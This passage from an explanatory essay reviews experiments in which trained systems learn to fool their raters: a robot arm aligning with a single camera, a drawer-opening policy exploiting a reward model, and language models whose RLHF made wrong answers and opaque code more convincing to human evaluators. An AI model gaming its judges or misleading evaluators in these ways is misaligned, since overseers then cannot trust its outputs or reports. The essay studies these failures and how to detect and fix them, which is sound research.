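Dharna and colleagues made the source clearer in August 2026. They set out to check the accuracy of the 26 anecdotes in their collection and contacted some of the researchers involved. Sixteen of the anecdotes were new, and the other ten, including the robot hand, came from the public record. The list of sources cites only OpenAI's post for the robot hand. Krakovna co-wrote both this collection and DeepMind's post, which had credited the paper six years earlier.

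Their long quotation from OpenAI is less exact. It joins the post's early passage about comparing clips to its later passage about the robot without marking the gap, and it leaves out OpenAI's remark that the thick white lines are visible in the animation of the trick.

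## Experiments on systems that learn to fool their raters

OpenAI gave no success rates for the false grasp. Several later experiments measured true success separately from the rater's judgment, so they give a better idea of how large the gap between the two can become and what closes it.

### A reaching arm that lined up with the camera

The closest parallel is a 2025 course project by three Stanford students. They trained a simulated robot arm to move its gripper to a red target; there was no object to pick up. In place of a human rater, they used Gemma 3, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. They gave it a picture of the scene and asked for the distance in pixels between the gripper and the target. The arm received a higher reward when the estimated distance was smaller.

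The students chose this task because it resembled OpenAI's, and they expected the arm to stop in front of or behind the target. Before training, they compared the model's rewards with the true distances. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper and the target were equally far from the camera, but −0.2 when one was behind the other.

The trained arm behaved as the students expected. In tests with 100 random targets, more than 80% of its final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight, but only 7% of attempts came within 0.05 units of the target, the threshold for success. The students then gave half of the parallel simulations a front view and the other half a side view. They describe this as randomising the camera position, although they used only two views. Success rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12 units of the target. Each simulation still had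 one camera, but they all trained the same policy, so a position that looked right only from the front lost reward in the simulations with a side view.

This is good evidence that the single viewpoint caused most of the problem, but it is student work on one task. Training took more than 30 hours, which limited the number of runs, and the write-up gives the original success rate as 7% in some places and 0% in another. The arm still missed most of the time after the fix.

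The prompt probably contributed to the error. Distance in pixels leaves out depth, and the students also told the model that if it could not see the target, the gripper must be hiding it and was probably close to it. So a gripper that blocked the view could earn a high reward simply because the model followed its instructions. OpenAI did not report giving its raters any such rule. The project shows that a policy can easily find this kind of error in a rater's judgment, but not how often a rater would make it without that prompt.

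### Other robots with models as raters

Some robotics researchers have avoided the problem by changing the images. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used much the same method as the 2017 work, but had a vision-language model compare pairs of still images in place of a person. In three tasks with a simulated arm, they made the arm transparent so that the model could focus on the object. A transparent arm cannot hide the object, so these tasks could not produce a false grasp like OpenAI's. The researchers also restricted the method to tasks in which images are enough to judge success. On six of seven tasks, the results matched or beat those from preferences based on each task's own reward formula.

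Others add cameras. *RMTL* (2026) warns that a gripper may hide the cube it is handling, and uses the average of a vision-language model's scores from six fixed viewpoints as the reward. In one example, the six scores for the same moment differed substantially. Averaging reduces the reward for a trick but may not eliminate it. If a false grasp gets a full score from one camera and zero from the other five, it still earns a sixth of the full reward, which is more than a miss that scores zero from every camera.

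A second camera made only a small difference in *AnyviewMeter* (2026), which tested reward models on recordings of a real arm handling cups. One model's scores had a rank correlation with actual progress of 0.844 to 0.849 using either camera alone, and 0.869 when averaged over both. But these recordings were demonstrations of the tasks, not attempts by a policy trained to look successful from one camera angle, so the second camera had little deceptive behavior to reveal.

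Models can also misjudge what is clearly visible. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have put the toy, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured what happens when a policy trains on a reward with errors like these. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Robometer, a reward model for robots, scored the images. Training raised the success rate, initially 17.2%, by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate of opening the wrong drawer, initially 14.1%, by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead used the simulator's record of success as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer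 failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a real arm, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3% before training.

Nothing was hidden here, and a person watching would have noticed the wrong drawer. In that respect the case is more like the boat race than the robot hand. But the explanation that Luo and colleagues give is useful for the false grasp too. They consider training that maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. In theory, the best policy under this penalty is

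$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here π₀(τ) is the initial probability of a sequence of behaviour τ, r(τ) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, a kind of behaviour becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the behaviour it can replace. Wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61 on Robometer and successes averaged 0.64, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Wrong-drawer attempts therefore became more common along with successes, even though they scored slightly lower, and ordinary failures became less common.

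By the same reasoning, a false grasp could spread even if raters never mistook it for a real one, as long as they preferred it to the misses that presumably filled early training. But if they consistently preferred real grasps to false ones, stronger training should eventually favour real grasps, provided the robot could perform them reliably.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a check to run before training. They run the initial policy, label the outcomes, and see whether wrong-object failures score higher than the behaviour they compete with. The check's prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made it before training. In a block-stacking task with three arrangements, the check correctly identified the only one in which the failures would become more common, rising from 20% to 69%. The check needs only 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training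 run. Without a simulator, a person can label the outcomes from videos. This would work for drawers, but someone who watched a false grasp from the original camera angle would probably label it a success.

They also found a fix. After each attempt, the software moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its starting position, rendered the pictures again and had Robometer score those, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as when the simulator's record of success replaced Robometer's scores. The fix needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also did well on the real arm, opening the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

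*MONA* (2025), by contrast, creates the blind spot on purpose to study it. An agent on a small grid earns reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The agent can push one block in front of the camera and then collect the reward more than once. The setup looks a lot like the robot hand, but because the researchers designed the loophole, the experiment does not show that such loopholes arise by accident.

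### Language models and human raters

The robot experiments above used models or fixed rules as judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training also makes language models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems for which the model wrote solutions in Python. Correctness was known for both tasks, because several people without a time limit had settled the right answers for QuALITY, and APPS has an average of 34 tests per problem.

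The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one learned from human judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so a program earned reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average.

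People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five raters hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the answers to the questions, with three minutes for each one and access to the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

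| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of QuALITY arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three versions. In the Chatbot Arena version, shown in the paper's opening figure, approval rose by 9.4 points, correctness fell by 1.8 points, and the raters' error rate rose by 7.4 points. In the first version, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

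Raters used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from after training, so lack of effort does not explain this result. Their comments and the outputs suggest other reasons. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, a wrong program from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find. The one from after training passed only 26.8%, yet it passed every test the rater wrote.

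Aids for raters may help less than expected. Being able to run code should have helped the raters, but the training reward was also based on simple tests, so training favoured programs that passed the kind of check raters tended to make.

Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic aid, a probe that looks for signs of wrong output in a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that other researchers had trained to write it. Their probe did little better than chance on the programs in this study. Park and colleagues had recommended research on such lie detectors. This result suggests that a detector that works on models trained to deceive may not work on models that become misleading in other ways.

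Another control supports the view that the flawed rewards were the cause. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, correctness rose and raters approved far fewer additional wrong outputs.

In the 2017 case, OpenAI's raters supplied the reward throughout training, while the raters in this study only assessed the finished models. These raters also faced a different limit, which was time. They had the whole passage but only three minutes to judge it, and reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace.

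### Was the misleading behaviour unintended?

Wen and colleagues called the behaviour unintended because they used what they described as a standard training process, with no instructions or examples that encouraged the models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the process was less standard than it seemed.

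During training, the software cut each passage to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. The critics used GPT-4o to check the questions, and it rated 86% to 88% of them as unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models received none of the passage. So the model usually could not work out the right answer, the reward model could not recognise it, and about the only way to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively. The software also cut about a third of the programming problems short.

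Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version. With the original setup, they too found that reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

They attributed the original result entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up test does not fully support this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but the original pattern did not return, so the newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered. They also counted only cases where reward rose and accuracy fell, which would miss a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat. They did not repeat the human study, the other question-answering version or the programming training. They doubted that the flaws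 explained most of the programming result.

In their reply, Wen and colleagues said that they had limited the reward model deliberately, because people with little time cannot check a long article either and many training systems cut long texts. They also said that they had not trained or instructed the model to deceive, though they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

The reply is a reasonable defense of hiding the passage from the reward model, since the robot hand is interesting because its judge could not see the relevant facts. But it does not justify hiding the passage from the model being trained. OpenAI's robot could presumably have learned a real grasp, which the white lines were supposed to help it do, whereas this model mostly had no way to learn the right answer. The paper did not explain the choice. An appendix table omits the passage from both models' inputs, but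 readers could easily take this for shorthand. The question-answering results show that people can be fooled by a model that trained under a badly informed judge. They are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces the same effect when honest answers are available. The programming results are less affected, but nobody has rerun them with the full problems.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared language models before and after RLHF on other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, but misleading language became more common. On questions about politics, vague wording rose by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. These figures describe how responses were worded, so they do not measure how often an evaluator accepted a false answer.

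### What the raters believed

The table compares the experiments in which a system trained on a limited or mistaken judge with OpenAI's case.

| Experiment | Who judged | What the judge lacked | True success measured? | Did the experimenters intend the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's robot hand | People, during training | Depth | No figures reported | No |
| Reaching arm | A vision-language model | Depth | Yes | They predicted it, and their prompt encouraged it |
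| Luo and colleagues | A reward model | Nothing, but it misjudged which drawer mattered | Yes | No, they used an existing reward model |
| *MONA* | A fixed rule and a camera | A clear view of the hole | Yes | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models or simple tests during training, people afterwards | The passage or most tests during training, time afterwards | Yes | Disputed |

Only Wen and colleagues recorded what people thought of the outputs. Their raters gave a confidence level and a written reason with each verdict, and after the model was trained, more of them were completely confident in wrong answers to the questions. OpenAI's post includes no such records, so we don't know what its raters believed.

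Asking raters later might not have settled this. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people compare texts and then secretly swapped their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Raters who can mistake the opposite choice for their own may also give an unreliable account of their reasons for choosing. Wen's raters gave their reasons as they judged, which reduces this problem.

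Replacing people with models did not solve the problem. Wu tested fifteen language models as judges, and they detected nearly all swaps when their earlier reasoning was still in context but missed more than half without it.

Wu also corrupted the preference data used to train a reward model. With half of the preferences corrupted, picking the outputs that the reward model scored highest worked no better than picking at random. Yet the scores of the chosen outputs kept rising as there were more outputs to choose from, so anyone who looked only at those scores would have thought the outputs were steadily improving.
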